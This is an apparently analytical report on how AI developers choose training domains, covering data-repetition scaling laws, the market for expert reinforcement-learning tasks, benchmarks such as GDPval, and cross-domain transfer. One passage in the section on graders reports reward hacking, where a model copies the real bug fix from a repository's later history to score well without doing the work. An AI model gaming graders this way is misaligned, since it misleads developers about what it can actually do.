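In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) measured how many times scarce data can be repeated in training before it does harm. They ran more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, mixing a scarce target, such as German text, mathematics or scientific papers, with an unlimited supply of general web text. Earlier experiments, which repeated the entire training set, had produced a rule of thumb of about four passes. When the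 target was mixed with fresh web text, the best number of passes rose to 15 to 20. The onset of harm depended on the number of passes and not on the domain's share of the mixture, so a 20% share could be safe for a large collection and damaging for a small one. Repetition began to harm larger models sooner, but they still reached a lower loss before that point.

Their scaling law discounts repeated text. If a domain has D tokens and the model reads them n times, they are worth

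D·(1 + k·(1 − e^(−(n−1)/k)))

tokens of fresh text, where k is a constant fitted to the runs. If k were 10, five passes would be worth 4.3 fresh ones and twenty passes would be worth 9.5. No number of passes could be worth more than eleven. The full law adds the tokens of general text and a penalty that grows with the domain's share. It is far from exact: developers following its recommendations would have wasted a median of 26% of their training tokens compared with the best mixture found by experiment. Ignoring repetition would have wasted 88%.

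Other experiments found a lower limit. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) got the best results after five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the amount of scarce text. The smallest collection Li, Gu and colleagues used equalled 2.5% of the training run, while many of the collections used at Apple were well under 1%. When Sedova and colleagues used collections adding up to 10% of a run, their best number of passes also stayed below seven.

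The studies' results also differ on how model size affects the best number of passes, for a similar reason. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, held a collection of medical papers fixed at 100 million tokens and found that the best number of passes fell from 11 to 8 as the model grew from 200 to 520 million parameters. Li and colleagues saw it rise slightly with model size, but they enlarged the collection and the training run along with the model. A small field is closer to the first case, because its literature does not grow when a developer builds a bigger model.

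Repetition can also harm the rest of the model, so developers have a reason to limit it. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents. In the worst case, at around 100 repeats, a 344-million-parameter model did no better on general text than one trained without repetition using two thirds of the computing power. A few repeats do much less harm. When Li and colleagues replaced fresh mathematics with mathematics repeated up to four times, the loss on news and scientific papers barely changed. A developer could therefore repeat an unprofitable subject's data a few times with little harm to the model's performance on profitable subjects, but repeating it a hundred times could noticeably weaken that performance.

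A very small domain may thus reach the limit on repetition before it reaches the critical share, at which the model starts to learn it. Even with twenty passes, a field with 100 million tokens of text would fill only 0.013% of a run of 15 trillion. Larger models have a lower critical share, but they usually train on more text, which dilutes the field and offsets much of the benefit. If training data grows in proportion to the model, a tenfold increase in size cuts the field's share by a factor of 10 and the critical share by a factor of 14 to 19, so the field's share rises relative to the critical share by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9.

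### Subsampling and compact rephrasing

The knapsack condition depends on how often each fact comes up, so a developer can also satisfy it without giving the domain any more weight. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One was simply to throw away part of the dataset at random, so that the facts that remained came up more often. They tested it on the 410-million-parameter model, with biographies at a fixed 20% of the mixture:

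| Biographies kept (%) | Accuracy over all 1.28 million people (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 62.5 | 1.2 |
| 56.25 | 39.8 |
| 50 | 37.5 |
| 25 | 23.5 |

The model learned nearly everyone in the data when only a quarter of the people were kept, but nobody when all of them were kept. The share at which learning jumps also supports the theory. If 20% of the mixture is enough for between 720,000 and 800,000 people, the theory implies that 1.28 million would need about 30%, and the model failed at 30% and succeeded at 40%. The formula seems to predict the effect of the number of facts more reliably than the effect of model size.

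Training on a subsample of the biographies only slightly reduced performance on other tasks. With 56.25% of the biographies, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests was 1.1 points lower than with none. Keeping all the biographies and raising their share of the training data to 30% lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and the model learned nothing about the people in them.

The other remedy was to restate facts briefly. The team tested this on real text, the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, each with ten paraphrases. These made up 10% of the training mixture. The team then added one-line entries containing only a name, a date of birth and an occupation, and kept the total share at 10%. When these entries amounted to a tenth of the length of the original dataset, each fact came up about twice as often, and a partly trained 410-million-parameter model learned four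 times as many facts. At three tenths, it learned 20 times as many. Scores on the standard tests hardly changed. Subsampling the dataset to half the people raised the number of facts learned fourfold.

Both remedies take few resources, so a model does not always have to be weak in a small domain to be strong elsewhere. But somebody has to work on that domain specifically, and an expected financial return is one reason to assign an engineer to it. Subsampling also means that the model does not learn the discarded facts. A one-line entry can hold a birth date but not the reasoning behind a proof or the way specialists weigh evidence, and the slope experiment suggests that a model learns a procedure only if the procedure itself appears often enough in the data.

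When the boundary of a scarce domain is a matter of judgement, a developer can widen it instead. Sedova and colleagues compared a very strict quality filter, which kept 26 million tokens, with looser ones. After 30 billion tokens of training, loss on the target text was 2.80 with the strict filter and 2.33 with a looser filter that kept most of the best tenth of documents. When ten times as much text was available, the looser filter no longer had an advantage.

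### Leading models and real domains

The biography experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the largest of them give the weakest evidence. Gu and colleagues saw thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only two billion and one billion tokens, with biographies of 20,000 and 10,000 people respectively. A 6.9-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for 10,000 biographies, so its failure to learn them when they were a small share of the data may be due more to short training than to competition for capacity.

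Tests of finished models are more informative about the effect of size. Gu and colleagues asked Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models about people, places and works of varying obscurity, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each topic appears in training data. Within each family, larger models could answer reliably about less popular topics, and the minimum popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) extended this kind of test to 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy on 1,400 factual questions rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models of a given size did not recall significantly more than older ones, so better training methods had not made up for a lack of parameters. A threshold evidently remains even in very large models, since one with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably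 name the speciality and one genuine work or affiliation of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations.

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters. In Li's data, the total number of parameters predicts factual recall better than the number used for each token, so this design should lower the threshold for rare facts. But it also lowers the limit on repetition. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that the performance of small mixture-of-experts models began to decline at about four passes over the same data, compared with about eight for ordinary models that use as many parameters per token.

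Unlike the facts in the biographies, facts in real domains are not equally common. In a medical collection, some facts are repeated on thousands of other pages and others appear in a single case report. Gu and colleagues expect each fact or procedure in such data to have its own threshold, which would blur the sharp jump. A model might then learn a field's textbook material and almost none of its specialist literature, and its average score would rise smoothly as the field's share grew. Smooth curves in other experiments are compatible with this, although not all of them fit easily. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models whose accuracy on invented facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, with no sudden jump. *LMEnt* (2025) presents evidence that what a model learns does not depend on frequency alone,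 and that the timing and wording of a fact may matter too. The exact thresholds in the biography experiment are therefore a poor guide to any real subject.

The knapsack argument also assumes that the biographies and the web text have no information in common. Real domains overlap with the rest of the web, so a model may see a fact often enough to learn it even if the fact's own domain gets no extra weight. Overlap can also reduce the harm from repetition. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated scientific papers with fresh web text, the repetition did less damage as the papers' share fell. They found no such benefit for repeated code and attribute this to code being less like web text. A specialised domain with its own notation or vocabulary would presumably benefit less from overlap than one written in ordinary prose.

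Adding data about a neglected subject late in training may not make up for leaving it out earlier. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued training existing models on documents about real places and other entities. The models briefly learned facts about frequently mentioned entities but then forgot them, and they learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned ones.

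Thresholds are another reason to distrust trials on small models. A very small model may learn nothing from specialist text that a large one would learn well, so a developer could wrongly discard the text. A dataset could also do well in a trial like Meta's for Llama 3, which gave the dataset being tested 30% of the weight, but teach the finished model very little if it made up only 0.01% of the training data.

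## The market for expert data and reinforcement-learning tasks

Developers pay for much of their post-training data task by task, and their orders are the most direct public evidence on whether expected revenue affects which data they choose. The orders are weaker evidence on whether the data improves the model, because developers rarely publish the results.

### How companies build and grade a task

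Each RL task pairs a prompt with a grader inside an environment. The environment determines which actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and what those actions do. Barber and Denain describe an imitation of Excel in which the model must build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one because setting up a repository is cheap.

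During training, the model attempts the same task many times and learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If it has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it has a 0.1% chance on each attempt, that falls to 6%, so most of the computing power spent on very hard tasks is wasted. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, so that the hardest become learnable as training goes on. The interviewee also suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Even a commercially valuable domain is hard to train on if nobody can write tasks of intermediate difficulty for it.

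Software has a great advantage here, because programmers' past work supplies both the tasks and the graders. Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science* how a public project called SWE-rebench turned old code into tasks. It started with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository, and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that described the problem adequately and that included tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after the programmer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing else. Fewer than 5% of the pull requests passed these checks, which left 21,336 tasks that nobody had to write. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted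 from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Developers can make more tasks by having a model plant bugs in working programs.

No comparable way to check answers exists for advertising copy or financial analysis. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT. Mercor, a company that sells training data, then hired her. On her project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric, which is a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A language model can use the rubric to grade later attempts. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. According to the feature, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on standards of this kind. A developer can therefore pay to make answers easier to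 check in a domain that looks lucrative.

The graders are still imperfect. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search the repository's later history and copy the real fix. One founder said ruling this out takes "many many iterations". Even well-known coding tests have faults. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on companies that sell AI training data, reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 of the benchmark's tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. Graders are presumably worse in fields where few people can recognise a wrong answer.

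### What developers buy

Barber and Denain's interviewees agree on the order in which domains entered the market, with coding and mathematics first. Those two remain the most plentiful, but in early 2026 the fastest growth seemed to be in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer's record or making slides from a brief. One founder expected demand for these workflows to "explode". The interviewees are anonymous, and the sellers among them have a reason to talk up demand.

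Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, also found coding most in demand. They believe some buyers acquire failed startups just for their private code. They say Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more. Both have moved beyond code. OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites to train an agent that uses a browser, and Anthropic is expanding into computer use and biology. Spending on photography, music and design has also risen, which Kourabi and Patel attribute to a wish for breadth. Revenue alone explains spending on those subjects less well than it explains spending on spreadsheets.

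Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "labs want models that do economically valuable work". Foody runs Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and was announcing $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion, so had a strong incentive to tie the product to economic value. But Mercor has also acted on this view by buying Deeptune in 2026, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.

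### Prices and total spending

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Environments cost extra, at about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Chinese prices look similar. 虎嗅网 quotes 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work.

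An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. This premium may be the best evidence of competitive motives in this market, because a task is just as useful for training a model when a rival has it too. The buyer pays extra only to keep others from catching up. Paying the premium makes sense for a company that expects a lead in the domain to bring in customers, but a laboratory competing for prestige might pay it too.

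According to 虎嗅网, Chinese developers have also started to calculate the return on their data purchases, run comparisons to isolate a dataset's effect, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. They could measure this return in benchmark points per yuan, without forecasting sales.

Spending in this market has grown quickly. In September 2025, Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) cites a Mercor financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news site. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year, of which about two thirds went to contractors. The contractors'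 share roughly matches the figure in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, which reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers, though some or most of that goes to things other than RL environments.

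Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from AI startups and large companies that want models adapted to their own work. If that happens, the supply of new tasks will depend even more on which businesses can pay for them.

### Pay by profession

Hourly pay is a poor guide to what laboratories value. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Yet coding is the domain in greatest demand. An hourly rate depends heavily on what the expert could earn elsewhere and how many such experts there are. Measuring a laboratory's interest in a domain would require multiplying the rate by the number of hours bought, which nobody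 publishes.

Rates also differ enormously between the platforms that recruit the experts. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's compilation of public advertisements, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated rate on 4 December 2026. It gives each platform's median rate in a field:

| Field | Lowest platform median ($ per hour) | Highest platform median ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
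| Medicine and nursing | 37 | 180 |
| Law | 20 | 141 |
| Finance and accounting | 18 | 180 |
| Software and IT | 30 | 110 |

Some of this spread probably comes from hiring in different countries. Among roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour both for mathematics and science and for red-teaming and AI safety. Red-teamers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that its developer can correct it. Laboratories are evidently willing to pay well for this work, but again the rate doesn't show how much of it they buy. Advertised rates can also be a poor guide to what people earn, because contractors may work few hours. Mercor's $4 million a day comes to about $133 per contractor, or an hour and a half of work at $90.

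The physicists are a small piece of evidence against a purely commercial account, since few customers need help with condensed-matter physics. An AI lab might want such problems because they are difficult, because they impress people, or because it hopes the reasoning will carry over to other work.

### The cost of covering a neglected domain

If tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, a developer could buy 1,000 of them in a neglected domain for $0.2 million to $2 million. It would then have to train on them. Mechanize, a startup that builds software-engineering tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute per task during RL training, which adds $2.4 million. The table extends the sum to some larger purchases, on the assumption that the same prices apply in every domain:

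| Purchase | Tasks ($ million) | Compute ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks in one domain | 0.2–2 | 2.4 | 2.6–4.4 |
| The same tasks at five times the price, for exclusive use | 1–10 | 2.4 | 3.4–12.4 |
| 24,667 tasks in one domain, as many as DeepSeek used for coding | 5–49 | 59 | 64–109 |
| 1,000 tasks in each of 923 US occupations | 185–1,846 | 2,215 | 2,400–4,061 |

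Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour. A thousand tasks in one domain, including the compute to train on them, would cost less than an hour's spending. Matching DeepSeek's number of coding tasks would cost at most about a day's spending. Cost therefore can't explain why a leading laboratory neglects any particular domain, but it might explain why none covers every domain, since 1,000 tasks for every occupation would take 6–10% of a year's compute budget.

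These sums are incomplete. No published experiment shows that 1,000 tasks are enough to make a model competent in a new field, the first few hundred tasks might be poor, and the field may need its own software environment. The largest omission is probably staff time. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, and that the main bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. Contractors may, for instance, secretly use a language model to write their tasks. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

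A shortage of good managers would force a developer to choose among domains even if it could afford them all. If it had enough managers to supervise twenty, expected revenue would be an obvious basis for choosing which twenty. The compute also has other uses. In the first row of the table, the tasks account for only 8–45% of the total cost, so a developer that received them for free would still pay most of the bill. An hour's spending is small, but the developer could always put that money into more coding tasks instead.

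The calculation also assumes that someone can write a reliable grader for $2,000 or less. In a field where experts disagree about what counts as good work, a laboratory might end up buying 1,000 tasks that train the model to satisfy one contractor's preferences. If a laboratory buys no tasks in a field, outsiders can't tell whether it considers the field a low priority or finds the work too hard to check.

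### GDPval, a benchmark built around economic value

OpenAI has published one case in which it chose domains explicitly by their economic weight. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models do "real-world economically valuable tasks". OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it considered only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer, and chose the five with the largest total wages. Workers in the final 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

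Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for OpenAI based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. The tasks include preparing a tax return for a fictitious client and cutting a commercial from stock footage. OpenAI valued each task in dollars by multiplying the time an expert would need by the median hourly wage in the occupation.

Grading was slow and expensive. Experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and humans, and each comparison took over an hour. For the public subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts judge each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time if the experts judged each one separately. At $90 an hour, testing one model would cost about $180,000. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed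 with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

These tasks are hard to check, but OpenAI chose the occupations for their economic value and paid to make the work gradable. Convenience did limit which tasks it used within each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversation with other people. They also gave the model all the context in advance, whereas real workers often have to find it themselves.

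GDPval's selection rule ranks occupations by total wages, so a well-paid profession with few members can rank below an ordinary one with many. Agriculture, at about 1% of US GDP, is too small a sector to qualify at all. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) begins to fill such gaps with GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and bioinformatics scientists. With only about two tasks per occupation, GDPWorks can serve as a rough test but is far too small for training.

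GDPval is a test, so it affects training only if developers treat it as a target benchmark, which they may well do. OpenAI has said that it creates training data with professionals to improve its models at knowledge work, and GDPval scores rose fast. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of the public tasks. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel put the figure for GPT-5.2 at around 71%. New training data is only one possible reason for the rise. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by five points just by instructing it to check its work and formatting more carefully.

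GDPval also measures value to the US economy, which is different from value to OpenAI. Workers in an occupation can earn hundreds of billions of dollars in total while their employers buy few AI subscriptions, perhaps because the employers distrust the tools or the law requires a human signature. The benchmark shows that OpenAI considers economic value when it chooses what to measure, but it doesn't reveal the company's revenue forecasts.

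### Value, checkability or familiarity with code

Across the whole field, effort seems to follow economic value much less closely. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. The team sampled 10,288 tasks and used a language model to match each to occupations and skills in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. Human annotators checked 90 examples and mostly agreed with the model.

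Computer and mathematical work dominated the benchmarks, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. The fact that many other jobs involve physical labour can't explain the whole mismatch. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management made up just 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and made up 0.3%. Management also accounts for a large share of total wages, so benchmark designers who ranked domains by economic value should have given it far more attention. Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the pattern better, because designers prefer work with clear instructions and easily verified results.

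This is good evidence that checkability affects what researchers measure, but weaker evidence about what companies buy. Many of the 43 benchmarks come from universities, which don't sell AI models, and the tasks that companies buy are mostly private. Total wages are also only a rough measure of commercial value. Programmers adopted AI tools early and pay for them, so coding may be worth more to an AI developer than its share of wages suggests. Wang and colleagues add that agents can use software to do work in many other fields, in which case some of the effort spent on code is also an investment in those fields.

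Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a similar method and finds a stronger link between benchmark coverage and economic value. It examines 29 benchmarks and counts a task from O*NET as covered if at least five benchmark prompts match it. By this standard, 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task, and Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. A task is more likely to be covered when its occupation's total wages are higher, whether or not AI could readily help with it.

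Part of that result comes from how Mercor chose the benchmarks. It prioritized economically valuable tasks and capped the number of benchmarks in each group of occupations, largely because software engineering would otherwise have dominated. Any benchmark that picks its occupations by total wages, as GDPval does, would also produce the pattern automatically. Mercor also has a financial interest in the gaps, because it sells data for the uncovered jobs. Mercor describes the results as provisional.

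In the map, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could help with their work to a similar degree. All three occupations handle much the same kinds of document, and checking whether a secretary has filed the right form should, if anything, be easier than checking a lawyer's advice. The difference is therefore not well explained by a scarcity of text or the difficulty of checking the work, but lawyers' much larger wage bill does explain it well. Prestige might explain it too, since a model that can do a lawyer's job would attract more publicity.

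The influence of developers' own familiarity with code is the hardest to isolate, because programming is also lucrative and easy to check. Kourabi and Patel report that researchers on different teams at Google DeepMind drive the buying of environments, and that they are mainly interested in coding and computer use, especially tasks related to machine learning. This may reflect their familiarity with code, since they can judge such tasks themselves. But they also benefit from a model that helps with their research, so self-interest would lead to the same purchases.

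Researchers' familiarity with a field probably mattered more when they wrote most of the tasks themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and prompting skill now matter more for writing tasks than knowledge of machine learning, and laboratories can hire domain experts by the hour. Their purchases in law, medicine and accounting show that they will pay for this expertise even when the work is unfamiliar to researchers and hard to check. Familiarity and ease of checking can explain why the market began with code and mathematics, but expected revenue fits the later move into office work and the professions better.

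## Whether training in profitable domains improves the others

A developer that buys coding tasks because coding brings in revenue may end up with a model that is also better at law and biology. If skills transfer broadly enough, it hardly matters which domains a developer pays for, and commercial value can't explain much of why models are better at some things than others. The Olmo 3 data mixtures offer some support for this objection, since the mixture chosen for mathematics also brought most of the possible improvement in code. But mathematics and code have a lot in common, and the objection holds only if skills also transfer between much less similar domains.

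### Scores that rise together

The best evidence that AI models have a general skill comes from comparing finished models. Epoch AI combines results from 39 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this score predicts a model's results on individual benchmarks very well, which it would not do if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills.

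The same analysis uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest were fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30. A model that did well on graduate-level science questions therefore tended to do well at competition mathematics, repairing software and playing games too.

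Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If training in mathematics improved only mathematics, the difference between those two figures would probably be much bigger.

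Even skills that earn almost nothing have improved quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report on tests in which models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, by clicking on a screen. In six months, the leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Developers probably don't expect much revenue from card games. On the general-skill view, the models got better at the game as a by-product of developers improving them for paying customers. Developers might also train on games directly, because games require the same planning and clicking as office software.

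### What the correlations leave open

Comparisons between finished models don't reveal what would happen if a developer trained on one domain alone, because developers with large budgets can spend more on everything. A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that there is no transfer at all, and that skill in domain k depends only on the money spent on it, which is the developer's budget B times the domain's share sₖ:

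skillₖ = log₁₀(B·sₖ) = log₁₀B + log₁₀sₖ

If every developer uses the same shares, only B differs from model to model. Scores in any two domains then have a correlation of exactly 1, even though training in one never helps the other. A domain with a 0.1% share also stays two units behind one with a 10% share, and the budget would have to grow a hundredfold for it to reach the larger domain's current level. Correlation measures whether domains improve together, not the distance between them, so it can be high even if a neglected domain improves with every new model but always lags.

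The wide range of model release dates probably inflates Epoch AI's correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, and one benchmark in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. For the principal component analysis, Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the results of the most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

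Epoch AI describes two worlds in which models' scores would be correlated across benchmarks in much the same way. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them because customers want them. Domains without benchmarks would improve along with the rest in the deep world. In the contingent world, the correlation holds only among abilities that developers chose to work on, and they are unlikely to have chosen a domain that nobody tests.

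Benchmark designers often choose domains for their value, so the gaps in coverage are not random. GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from SemiAnalysis, covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues explain that they left out government and real estate to focus on the domains where the most advanced models will have the greatest impact. Even a perfect correlation between GDPx and a similar benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of how well models can do a town clerk's work. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that Epoch AI's index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of capability.

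One pattern in the data points towards the contingent world. After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker one that was only borderline significant. Models with high scores on it were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but comparatively poor at understanding video and at very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and has not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, where its models are not exceptional.

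A later generation shows a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives separate indices for the two subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was three points below Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI set the scale of its main index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about a year later, scores 150. If the software index follows the same scale, three points represent about two months of progress. A company's priorities do seem to affect what its models are best at, but the effect is small compared with the improvement that all the companies share. Because both subjects are lucrative and every leading developer works on them, the comparison doesn't show how far a domain that none of them works on would fall behind.

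### The Guru experiment

Researchers can separate transfer from the effect of bigger budgets by training copies of one model on different domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using Guru, a collection of about 92,000 RL tasks. Its six domains are mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation and questions about data in tables. In the simulation tasks, the model must predict a program's output or infer its input without running it.

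The team took 3,000 tasks from each domain. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each set separately and on all 18,000 tasks together. They continued each run until its scores levelled off, then tested every model on every domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose substantially even when the training tasks came from other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the training included tasks from the same domain. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes.

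Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. Qwen models were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL in almost any domain can draw out abilities they already have in those subjects, whereas less familiar kinds of task have to be learned from examples. If this is right, when a developer neglects a domain in pretraining, the model starts out weaker in that domain and also improves less in it when later trained in the profitable ones.

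The team found some support for this by letting the models try each problem many times. On AIME, a difficult math competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved as many problems as the trained one when both had 64 attempts. Training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On Zebra puzzles, training extended what the models could solve, even when they had many attempts. The evidence is mixed, because the larger trained model stayed ahead of its original on AIME however many attempts both had.

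Cheng, Hao and colleagues point out that other groups have raised Qwen's mathematics scores by rewarding it at random, or even for wrong answers. An improvement in mathematics after training on logic puzzles is therefore poor evidence that the puzzles taught the model any mathematics. Much of the apparent transfer into mathematics may be training bringing out ability the model already had, which can't help in domains where the model has little such ability.

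The pretraining explanation is only a hypothesis, and the simulation tasks fit it badly. They consist of computer code, which is plentiful in pretraining data, yet models still needed to train on them directly to improve. Task difficulty also explains some of the results. Within mathematics and code, training in other domains readily raised scores on the easier benchmarks but raised them much less on the harder ones. Scores barely rose on the benchmarks where they started lowest, which were in logic and simulation.

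### What breadth adds and costs

Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained on the whole of Guru and compared the result with models that other groups had built from the same Qwen2.5 base. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL had concentrated on mathematics, and General Reasoner on science and mathematics. These are scores in percent for the 7-billion-parameter versions on one benchmark from each domain:

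| Benchmark | Guru | General Reasoner | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.3 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.8 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 36.0 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CRUXEval-I (simulation) | 61.7 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 56.3 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 50.4 |

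The Zebra puzzle results probably make transfer look worse than it was. The benchmark gives partial credit, so even a model that filled in a puzzle at random should usually have earned some. Scores of 1% or less suggest that the narrower models often failed to give an answer in the required form. Part of what the Guru model learned from practice may have been how to format its answer. The groups also used different amounts and kinds of data, so the table is not a controlled experiment. In the simulation row, a model trained on mathematics did better than Guru at working out a program's input, which shows that training can transfer to at least some tasks of this kind.

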